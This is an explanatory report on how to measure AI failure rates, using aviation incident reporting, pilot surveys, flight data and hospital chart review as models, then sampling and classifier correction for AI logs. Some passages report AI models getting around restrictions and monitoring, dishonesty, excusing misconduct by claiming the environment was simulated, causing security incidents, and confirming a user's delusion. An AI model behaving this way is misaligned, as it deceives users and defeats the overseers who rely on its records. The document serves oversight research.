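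A better vocabulary for AI failures is possible. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used an international coding system with 27 broad categories of device problem. Two people who independently used it to code manufacturers' safety notices agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. But one category covers all software problems, from an ordinary crash to a biased prediction, and would need finer divisions. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a four-part classification for clinical AI failures, including advice that misses a dangerous drug interaction, but demonstrates it on only five illustrative cases.

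Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices with problems in both FDA reports and European safety notices, compared with 22 of the 826 with problems in neither. This doesn't show that reports can predict recalls, because manufacturers use safety notices to announce corrective action, and some notices may have resulted from the same decision as the recall.

#### News reports are a poor substitute

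A doctor who reports a suspected side effect knows the patient, the drug and roughly when treatment began. A journalist chooses an event because readers will care about it, often without knowing the model or its settings. If newspapers are especially interested in suicides involving one famous chatbot, suicide will make up a large share of that chatbot's reported incidents even if other chatbots are just as dangerous. The odds ratio can't remove this bias, because the bias affects a specific combination of product and failure.

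Dai, Raji and colleagues therefore propose collecting reports directly from the people who use or are affected by a particular system, and looking for patterns. They know of no public reporting system like this in mainstream use for AI. Social media can partly fill the gap, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but that problem affected many users and was entertaining to post about. A medical scribe that often gets complicated dosing schedules wrong would attract less attention.

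A hospital could find the scribe's errors by collecting clinicians' reports with the original text and their corrections. It would know which product they used and could record the version. It could also count appointments and calculate a rate of reported errors, so it wouldn't need disproportionality to make up for missing usage data. AI companies are in a similar position with complaints about their own products.

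Disproportionality would be more useful to a regulator that receives reports from many companies but can't see how much people use each product. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe AI failures and voluntary reporting for milder ones. The regulator would have to analyse mandatory and voluntary reports separately. Otherwise, a company that submitted every severe failure but attracted few voluntary reports would seem to have an unusually dangerous product because its milder failures were missing.

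## How does aviation combine voluntary reports, surveys and flight data?

Aviation regulators, like drug regulators, receive far more voluntary reports than they can investigate, and they can't calculate rates from those reports. The United States has tried to make up for this with two other sources of data. NASA telephoned a random sample of pilots and asked how often things had gone wrong, and airlines record what their aircraft do on ordinary flights. The survey ended after less than four years, and its published data are unfit for measuring rates because of mostly avoidable mistakes.

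### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

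The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive punishment for most people who used it. Many pilots still didn't want to describe their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore asked NASA to take over, because NASA does research and can't punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

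Anyone who notices a safety problem can send a report. In February 2026, 53% of reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 16% from pilots in general aviation (mainly private and business flying) and 15% from flight attendants. Air traffic controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each.

NASA removes anything that could identify the person who reported, and the FAA may not use the report to punish them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who sent NASA a report within ten days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must also have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought such a system might succeed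 without the waiver but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

### Reading every report, fully analysing some

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office gives an upper estimate of 126,000 a year. About 85% of those come through airlines, which forward reports their employees have already written for them. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

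Two analysts with long experience in aviation read each report within five working days. They assign it to broad categories, match it with other reports of the same event, and send an alert if somebody needs to act. They then choose some reports for full analysis. For each of these, they code the details, sometimes phone the person who filed the report, and publish an anonymous version in a public database.

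Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, obtained the selection rule from the system's managers. Five kinds of event always go into the public database:

- near midair collisions
- loss of control
- critical equipment problems
- severe conflicts on the ground
- controlled flight toward terrain, in which the crew has control of the aircraft but is heading for the ground

Analysts choose the rest by judgement. The managers estimated that about 13% of reports went into the database from 2008 to 2011, and FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20%. Flat funding was one limit. Analysts can also fully process every report on a subject for a while. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, says they were doing this for drones, hazardous materials and COVID-19.

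Leaving most reports out risks losing early evidence of a danger. Reynard writes that the staff thought many reports were trivial until later ones showed that they pointed to a real problem. But according to Rosenkrans, ASRS's internal record of every report omits the narrative, so analysts who discover a new danger may be unable to search the unselected reports for earlier examples.

By April 2026 NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. In one case that Hooey describes, a pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated after light turbulence. The aircraft had winglets (upturned wingtips) added after manufacture. The pilot's description was enough to prompt a search for similar incidents, and the FAA found about 40 and began a formal process to consider corrective action.

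### What the number of reports reflects

In NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, the agency warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, "although they are sometimes treated as such". The FAA also advises against using them to determine trends. The system's own history offers several reasons:

| What changed | Before | After |
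|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 reduced flying | 107,879 reports in 2019 | 65,656 in 2020 |
| Flight attendants got their own form in 1997 | 23 of their incidents in the database for 1996 | 388 for 1998 |
| A new programme began forwarding controllers' reports in late 2009 | At most 1,689 reports a year from controllers since 2001 | 8,474 in 2010 |

The first change affected exposure, and the other two affected reporting probability. None of them is evidence that a typical flight became safer or more dangerous.

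The protection that encourages people to report can also skew which events they report. Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, found that more than a third of the problems coded by analysts in the database involved a failure to follow an instruction, regulation or procedure. Such failures may be that common, but they are also the events for which pilots most need the waiver.

Publicity probably affects how many reports people file, too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a statistical study of US commercial aviation in which past accidents helped to predict later numbers of voluntary reports. This pattern is consistent with crashes making people more willing to report, but doesn't prove it. Pilots operating in Greece, meanwhile, told interviewers that worries about blame, stigma and their careers kept them from reporting.

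### A random survey of pilots

In 1997 a White House commission called for the fatal accident rate to fall by 80% within ten years. Fatal airline accidents are so rare, however, that their rate is slow to show whether a new rule or piece of equipment has helped. NASA wanted to measure more frequent events, such as bird strikes and rejected take-offs, and it wanted rates that didn't depend on who chose to report. Its answer was the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), which worked like this:

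1. Each month the team drew pilots at random from the FAA's public register.
2. It wrote to them and then telephoned.
3. Interviewers asked how many flights and hours each pilot had flown in a recent period, usually the last 60 days, and how many times each type of event had happened.
4. Analysts could then divide events by flights or hours to get a rate.

Between April 2001 and December 2004, interviewers completed 25,105 interviews with airline pilots. They also completed 4,777 with general aviation pilots over about nine months. The fullest review of the project, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), estimated overall response rates of 69% for airline pilots and 50% for general aviation pilots, counting pilots the team couldn't locate as non-responses. Among the airline pilots the team located, 85% completed the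 interview, which the reviewers considered excellent.

NASA withdrew its support towards the end of 2004 and handed the survey to the pilots' union, which replaced the telephone calls with cheaper internet surveys, as SpaceNews reported. The results might have been forgotten if the Associated Press had not requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009). NASA was criticized after the AP published a story about the project in October 2007, and began releasing the data that December.

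To protect the pilots' anonymity, NASA removed some details and made others less precise. The released files gave only the year of each interview, so the figures for 2001 combined interviews from before and after the September 11 attacks. They also gave flights and hours as ranges instead of exact numbers. The reviewers worked from these files because they never received the originals.

### What went wrong with the survey

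The register listed about 640,000 pilots but didn't show which ones flew for airlines. The team therefore selected people with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer's certificate. Modern airliners no longer carry a flight engineer, so the selection favoured older, more senior pilots, who tend to fly the biggest aircraft. The National Research Council found that wide-body aircraft made up 29.2% of the aircraft in the airline survey but 17.0% in official figures. Small aircraft made up 6.5% in the survey and 18.7% in official figures.

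The questions also mixed different kinds of flying. Interviewers asked airline pilots about "commercial" aircraft, and some pilots answered about business jets. The interviewers didn't record which aircraft or type of operation each event involved. This matters because the fatal accident rate for commuter and charter flights was more than 33 times the rate for scheduled airlines.

Suppose an event happens once per 1,000 hours on scheduled airlines and ten times per 1,000 hours on charter flights. If charters fall from 20% to 10% of the hours in the survey, the combined rate drops from 2.8 to 1.9 per 1,000 hours, although neither kind of flying has become safer.

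Pilots didn't have the facts to answer some of the survey questions. A pilot may see signs of an engine failure when a different component has failed, and only a later inspection or flight recorder data can show which it was. The survey team compared pilots' answers with official engine-failure figures and inferred that the FAA was undercounting. The National Research Council objected that the pilots used a broader definition of engine failure, which would almost certainly produce a higher rate even if the FAA had missed nothing.

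The denominators were unreliable too. Some pilots reported between 300 and 650 flights in 60 days, or 5 to 11 flights a day with no days off. The National Research Council thought even 150 to 200 might be unlikely at a large airline, given the legal limits on flying time. Inflated flight counts make the event rate look too low. Many event counts were also implausibly high, which raises the rate, but the two errors may not cancel.

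Most of these problems had remedies at the time:

| Problem | Could the team have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| No link between events and types of flying | Yes, by asking which aircraft and operation each event involved |
| Official terms with a different meaning | Yes, by adopting the official definitions or choosing other words |
| Implausible numbers | Mostly, by having the interview software query them and asking pilots to check their logbooks |
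| Redactions that hid the timing | Largely, by planning for anonymity and publication from the start |
| Too many pilots of large aircraft | Partly, by trying looser filters and measuring the bias early |
| Pilots without a usable phone number | Hardly, though the team could have checked whether they differed from the rest |

The reviewers found no sign that the team had planned how to analyse the data or had checked early results for faults. Checking the first few months of answers would probably have exposed the impossible flight totals while interviewers could still correct them.

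The National Research Council considered surveys a valid way to measure safety-related events, but recommended that nobody use this survey's public data to calculate rates or trends. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, was less critical. It concluded that the survey's design followed accepted principles, although the data might not represent the pilots it was meant to cover. The two assessments are compatible because selecting pilots at random doesn't help if they can't answer the questions.

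### Recording ordinary flights

Airlines can avoid relying on people's memory by using data from the aircraft's sensors. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes, they routinely collect data such as speed, altitude and engine settings from ordinary flights. Software then searches for *exceedances*, moments when a value passed a preset limit.

Suppose an airline wants to track steep approaches, which it defines as descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute at any point in the last 1,000 feet. If 300 of its 100,000 recorded landings qualify, the rate is 3 per 1,000 landings. Both counts come from the flight recordings, so nobody has to remember the event or decide to report it.

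The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence (turbulence without visible cloud) often differ considerably from the distance on the flight recorder. An airline that wanted to know how often turbulence causes a drop of more than 300 feet would therefore get a much better answer from recordings than from pilots' reports.

The rate still depends on the limit. If the airline starts counting drops of more than 200 feet, the number of events will rise even though the air is no rougher. But the airline can apply the new limit to any old recordings it has kept and compare the years fairly. The NAOMS team couldn't do the same, because it was too late to ask pilots a better question about flights from two years earlier.

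One airline may have too few flights to notice a rare problem, so the FAA also runs Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that pools data from many sources and operators. Airlines were the main participants at first, and *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes business-aviation operators beginning to join. Researchers can also study flight recordings alongside written reports. Jansen (2022) describes NASA algorithms that have been used on flight data, radar tracks and written safety reports.

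### What each source contributes

The near miss before the TWA crash illustrates how the sources differ. With modern flight data, an analyst could have found the earlier crew's low approach if someone had set a limit for height above the ground. But the analyst would have needed the crew's report to learn that they had misunderstood an instruction. A survey could have estimated how often crews around the country misunderstood similar instructions. That estimate would have helped the FAA decide whether to rewrite them, but it wasn't needed to warn other pilots about the mountain.

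Surveys can also reach pilots whose aircraft don't collect flight data. The National Research Council thought them especially useful for general aviation, where other information is scarce.

| Source | Best use | Main weakness | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Finding unfamiliar dangers and explaining why events happen | The count depends on who chooses to report | Reports from users and company staff |
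| Random survey | Estimating how often people experience a problem | People forget, or can't tell what happened | Surveys of users or the public |
| Flight data | Following trends in events with a fixed definition | Analysts miss whatever they haven't defined | Logs of what AI agents do |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pilots can lose their licences, so a waiver of penalties gives them a reason to report. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot faces no penalty and usually has little to gain from filling in a form. People who work with AI professionally, such as engineers who run agents or doctors who use AI scribes, are the most like pilots. An engineer might describe a near miss in which a colleague cut off an agent's access as it was about to delete a customer's data.

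That engineer may fear an employer more than a regulator, so a government promise of leniency would help only to a limited extent. The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests such a promise may not be enough even when people mainly fear the regulator. An AI reporting system would be more likely to succeed if a body with no power to punish ran it and kept reporters' names secret. As in aviation, a few large companies could supply most of the reports by forwarding those they already collect. Reports from the many businesses that build products on those companies' models would be harder to gather.

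A survey wouldn't need a register of AI users, because researchers could sample the general public. The National Research Council compares NAOMS with the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which interviewers ask Americans about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported to the police. A similar survey could estimate how many people lose money to voice-cloning scams. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so interviewers would do better to ask whether a caller had imitated someone the person knew. Researchers could then estimate separately how often such callers use AI.

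Researchers would also need to record which product each harm involved and what the person was using it for. Otherwise a shift from chatbots to agents could change the average rate, just as a shift from charter flights to airlines can.

Exposure is harder to define for consumer AI than for flying. Every flight has a take-off and a landing, and authorities count them. A chatbot conversation can be a single question about a recipe or months of discussion with someone in distress, so the incident rate per conversation can change simply because people talk for longer.

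Agent logs are much closer to flight data. A company can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes, then count the runs in which an agent deleted something the user had told it to keep. The same logs also give the total number of runs. If the company later finds a better definition of this failure, it can recount the stored runs.

An altitude of 500 feet means the same thing on every flight, however, but deleting a file may be a disaster in one run and exactly what the user wanted in the next. To tell which it was, a person or a screening classifier has to read the user's instructions as well as the agent's commands. Companies would also have to agree on definitions before anyone could pool their logs as ASIAS pools aviation data. Unlike aircraft, agents might also tamper with their own records. Some of the episodes Mills reported involved models trying to get around monitoring,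 so a company would need to keep the logs where its agents can't alter them.

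## How can random samples of AI records replace a full list?

An AI company that logs every conversation and agent run has far more records than its staff can read, but they can estimate how often something goes wrong by reading a random sample. If they pick 10,000 conversations at random and find a harmful answer in 20 of them, they can estimate the rate at about 0.2%. Allowing for chance in which conversations were picked, the true rate is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%.

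The estimate works because every conversation had the same chance of being selected, whether it went well or badly. There is no such guarantee with complaints, because nobody knows how likely a given conversation is to be reported.

Reviewers of a random sample can find harmful answers that no user noticed and no journalist wrote about, so an estimate based on the sample depends little on how many failures people report. The harm must still be visible in the record, and a chat log seldom shows whether a user followed bad medical advice the next day.

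### What hospitals found in randomly chosen charts

Hospitals long relied on staff to report *adverse events*, injuries that medical care causes or contributes to. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared those reports with patients' records. It covered 795 adults chosen at random from those admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004.

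The tool in the title saves reviewers from studying every chart in full. Nurses and pharmacists look for *triggers*, such as an abnormal lab result, a dose of an antidote or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor must confirm their conclusion. The study also tested software that searches the diagnostic codes hospitals assign when a patient leaves.

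| Method | Adverse events found | Affected patients detected at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review with triggers | 354 | 94.9% |
| Search of discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

The last column comes from a hospital where a separate team read the patients' complete records to check each method.

Chart review found almost 90 times as many events as voluntary reporting. The voluntary reports included none of the 14 cases in which staff had to intervene to save a patient's life. The gap is hard to blame on neglect, because all three hospitals had well-established safety programmes that had won outside recognition.

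About a third of admissions (33.2%) involved an adverse event. With 795 charts, the margin of error is only about 3 percentage points. The figure includes unpreventable harm, since the team didn't try to judge preventability. It is probably an underestimate, because reviewers could find only what staff had written down.

A hospital can repeat a review of random charts with little staff time. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital where reviewers read 20 random charts a month for four years. If a third of patients suffer harm, 20 charts give a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which is too wide to compare one month with the next. A year's 240 charts reduce the margin to about 6 points.

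Different reviewers can still reach different answers. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review that found an average kappa of 0.65 between people using the method, which is well above chance but far from perfect agreement. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) notes that published rates vary widely. An AI company that changed its reviewers or their instructions from one year to the next could therefore see its measured rate change for reasons unrelated to its models.

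Social media companies already use samples to estimate and publish how often people view content that breaks their rules. YouTube estimates a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, and Meta has a similar measure called prevalence. Both companies sample views instead of posts, so a rule-breaking video with a million views counts for much more than one that nobody watched. An AI company similarly has to choose whether to sample conversations, users or agent runs.

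### How many records are enough?

A few hundred charts are enough to measure hospital harm because it is so common. Many AI failures are thousands of times rarer, so a sample may contain none at all. That result is still informative. If failures occur at rate *p*, the chance that *n* random records include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

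**if *n* random records contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n***

A thousand clean conversations therefore leave room for a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The same rule gives the sample size for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| How often the failure occurs | Random records needed |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 300 |
| Once in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 300,000 |
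| Once in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of conversations, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A company with 10 billion conversations doesn't need a larger sample than a company with 100 million.

However, finding one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in 300,000 records is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 12 million to one in 54,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, reviewers would need to find roughly 100 failures. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, they would need to review about 10 million conversations. At five minutes each, this would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work.

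These figures also assume that each record is a separate draw. If a few users account for most of the failures, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, so analysts should report how many users the failures involve.

### Screening first, then sampling both groups

A *screening classifier*, an automated check that flags records for closer review, makes the work manageable. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 records and the classifier flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers then read a random sample of the flagged records and another of the unflagged ones:

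| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Records reviewed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Failures found | 100 | 1 |
| Records that each reviewed record represents | 20 | 198 |
| Estimated failures | 2,000 | 198 |
| 95% interval | about 1,700 to 2,400 | about 5 to 1,100 |

The total is about 2,200 failures, or 0.22% of all records, with a plausible range of roughly 1,800 to 3,200. If reviewers had instead read 5,500 records at random without a classifier, they would have found about 12 failures, and the range would have been about 1,100 to 3,800. Screening therefore narrows the range for the same amount of reading.

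Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged records, even though they contain only 9% of the estimated failures. Each additional failure found in the unflagged sample would raise the estimated total by 198, compared with 20 for the flagged sample.

The company needs a sample of the unflagged group to estimate how many failures the classifier missed, even though reviewers spend ten times as long on it and find almost nothing. Even if the 5,000 unflagged records had contained no failures, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would still allow for about 600 among the other records.

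The sample also gives a rough estimate of the share of failures the classifier catches. That share is about 91% (2,000 of 2,198), but it would be only 64% if the classifier had missed 1,100. Many classifiers give each record a score instead of a yes or no. Reviewers can group the unflagged records by score and read more of the borderline ones, where missed failures are most likely, as long as they weight each group's results by its size.

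### Correcting a classifier's count

A company may want a rate every week without repeating thousands of reviews. It might be tempted to publish the share of records that the classifier flags, but in the example that share is 1%, more than four times the estimated failure rate. Two properties of the classifier determine the gap. Its *detection rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless records that it flags. If the company knows both, it can correct the result:

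**true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

In the example, the classifier flagged about 8,000 of roughly 998,000 harmless records, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The corrected rate is (1% − 0.8%) ÷ (91% − 0.8%), or 0.22%, which matches the two-stage estimate.

The correction is fragile when failures are rare, because most of the flagged records are false alarms. A small error in the false-alarm rate can change the answer completely:

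| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.33% |
| 0.8% | 0.22% |
| 0.9% | 0.11% |
| 1.0% | 0% |

An error in the detection rate distorts the estimate less. If the classifier caught only 64% of failures instead of 91%, the corrected rate would rise from 0.22% to 0.32%.

The two error rates can also change, for example when a new model writes in a different style or users start asking about new subjects. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises from 0.8% to 1% while the true failure rate stays the same. The classifier would then flag about 1.2% of records. If the company applied last year's correction, it would report that failures had doubled, from 0.22% to 0.44%. To avoid this, the company has to review fresh samples of flagged and unflagged records regularly, and always after a change to the model or the classifier.

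### Rates that AI companies have published

Anthropic has published estimates from a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched this sample for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. It found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one example, an AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The team also looked for signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. It thinks its figures for actual harm are probably a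 minimum, because many users never come back to describe what happened.

With 1.5 million conversations, the margin of sampling error on the 0.076% figure is only about 0.004 percentage points. Errors by the models could affect the figure much more.

To check what the small model threw away, the team ran both models on 5,000 other conversations. The small model discarded 78% of them, including 12% of those that the larger model considered moderate or severe. If the small model missed the same share of severe cases in the main study, the 0.076% would rise to about 0.086%. But the larger model made the final judgement in this test, so the result doesn't reveal failures that both models missed. Users had also chosen to rate these 5,000 conversations with a thumbs up or down, so they weren't a random sample of ordinary use.

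False alarms are a bigger concern. If the larger model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,600, mistakes would make up half of the published rate. To test the model, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. This is good evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure such a small false-alarm rate. Even perfect agreement would only show that the rate is below about 6%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

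The average also combines kinds of use with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate could fall even if its advice about relationships didn't get any better.

The team could not use random samples to study the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Problems became more common in this group, especially from about June 2025. But as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may have less reason to rate ordinary conversations, so personal and emotional ones would make up a larger share of the rated group. Anthropic could have avoided this problem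 by drawing and rating a random sample every month and keeping only the totals.

#### Per response, per run or per user

Companies also publish rates in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%.

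An agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If 0.01% of completions involved getting around a restriction, and these were spread evenly, about 5% of 500-completion runs would include at least one. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs the rate per run. Published rates include only the cases that monitoring detects, so if it detects half of all cases, the true rates are twice as high.

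OpenAI's 0.15% figure for conversations about suicide, by contrast, is a share of weekly users. No two of these percentages can be compared until they are in the same unit.

Choosing the right group of records to sample matters just as much. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic estimated how often models in training excused one kind of misconduct by arguing that their surroundings were simulated. Staff sampled episodes from several families of tasks, had them graded, and weighted the results by the size of each family. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 0.14% of late-training episodes in certain computer tasks, but in only about 0.025% of all its training episodes. The lower figure would mislead a customer who wanted to use the model for those tasks.

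### Why a search for the worst cases doesn't give a rate

In its largest reviews of 2026, Anthropic instead tried to find every serious security incident that its models had caused outside the company during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, spread over six runs.

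The search missed a fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic had used to look for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it reported in September. An automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

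Dividing incidents by transcripts produces wildly different answers:

| Search | Runs with an incident | Transcripts searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| September | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The two groups contained different kinds of runs, so the 3,000-fold drop in the incident rate over the summer doesn't mean the models became 3,000 times safer. Anthropic chose the first group because its test runs carried a particular risk. The second also covered training, many tests unrelated to security and the logs of subordinate agents, and many of those transcripts may be from runs without internet access. The denominator of a meaningful rate should include only runs in which such an incident could have happened.

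The numerator is also incomplete, because a search for the worst cases leaves out those below a certain severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered significantly less severe. They don't contradict the September result that no others were as severe, but it would have been wrong to infer from that result that there were no others.

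It is also hard to tell how many serious incidents the September search could have missed. Anthropic's description of the search doesn't mention a random check of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage left unflagged. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but weak evidence. Anthropic knew about those incidents when it designed the search, so they weren't a random selection of serious incidents. Even if they had been, a search that detects only half of all serious incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

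Classifiers can miss serious incidents for reasons their designers didn't anticipate. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcript of one of the four incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's written reasoning, but about 50% when testers removed that reasoning. Checking a random sample of unflagged records can expose such a weakness if the failures are common enough to appear in the sample.

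A random sample of any practical size would be too small to find extremely rare incidents reliably. If Anthropic had drawn a million transcripts at random from the 481 million, the chance of including any of the seven known runs would have been about 1.5%. A targeted search was therefore the right way to look for more incidents, but a random sample would be better for estimating how often the milder problems occur.

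Sampling had already proved inadequate as a safeguard. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If it had sampled 10% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of including any of the six. The fourth incident happened in January, and nobody found it for about seven months.

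#### Records missing from the start

Searches and random samples both depend on the *sampling frame*, the list of records they start from. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in July were one gap in the frame, and a separate gap was much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that safety classifiers didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

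An estimate of misuse based on the classifier's logs would have left out all of those exchanges, however large the sample. A company can look for such gaps by comparing the number of records in the frame with an independent total, such as the number of responses its servers produced.

### Can outsiders check the rates?

People outside an AI company depend on it for these figures unless it lets them study its records. In 2026 Anthropic tried this with three groups: a Stanford laboratory that studies social uses of language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

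Each research group received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May 2026. Researchers wrote questions, such as what task a user was working on, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Software clustered similar answers and discarded clusters that were too small. The researchers received descriptions of the remaining clusters and the number of conversations in each, but never the conversations.

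None of the three studies set out to measure how often Claude causes harm. Stanford studied how people divide work with AI and found that in over half of the conversations, people handed consequential tasks to the AI. Oxford studied users' feelings, and METR estimated how much time coding agents save. The pilot shows that outsiders can get answers from a company's random sample, but Anthropic found the process slow and labour-intensive.

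#### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, which is a good reason not to let strangers read a random sample of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a test in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results. They identified no one, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

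The same protection makes errors hard to find. The researchers can't read the conversations, so they can't do the manual review that a two-stage estimate requires. Anthropic had them test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But people use chatbots differently in WildChat than in Claude's data, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data.

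Anthropic also warns that its tool tends to exaggerate problems. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault even in good responses. The company strongly advises against using the resulting groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

A rare failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and the privacy rules would probably remove such a small group. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. It could still publish a combined total for several rare failures, or draw a larger sample. To check the classifier, it could ask randomly selected users to let a person read their conversation. Some would refuse, perhaps more often after a sensitive conversation, but the company could at least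 report how many did.

#### Missing business customers

The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise accounts and the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their products. For coding agents, it covered only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The study of 1.5 million conversations also covered only consumer chats.

These limits exclude many settings where a mistake could be expensive, such as an agent that handles a bank's customer records. The consumer rate may not apply there, since businesses use different instructions and safeguards and give their agents different tasks.

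Businesses have legitimate reasons to keep their records confidential, and an AI company may have promised not to examine them. But a business could sample its own records and share only three numbers: how many runs it had, how many it reviewed and how many of those contained a failure. It would often recognise failures better than the AI company could, because it knows what the agent was supposed to do. A regulator or trade body could collect these numbers under a common definition of failure and combine them, weighting each business by its number of runs.

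#### Companies grading themselves

A company that measures its own failure rate usually chooses the definition, the sample and the classifier, and it can decide not to publish the result. Anthropic has an additional problem because it often uses Claude to judge Claude, and the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't publish only flattering results. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked there, reported that users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. They released their instructions to the classifier so that other companies could repeat the study. The pilot's contracts let the outside groups publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude.

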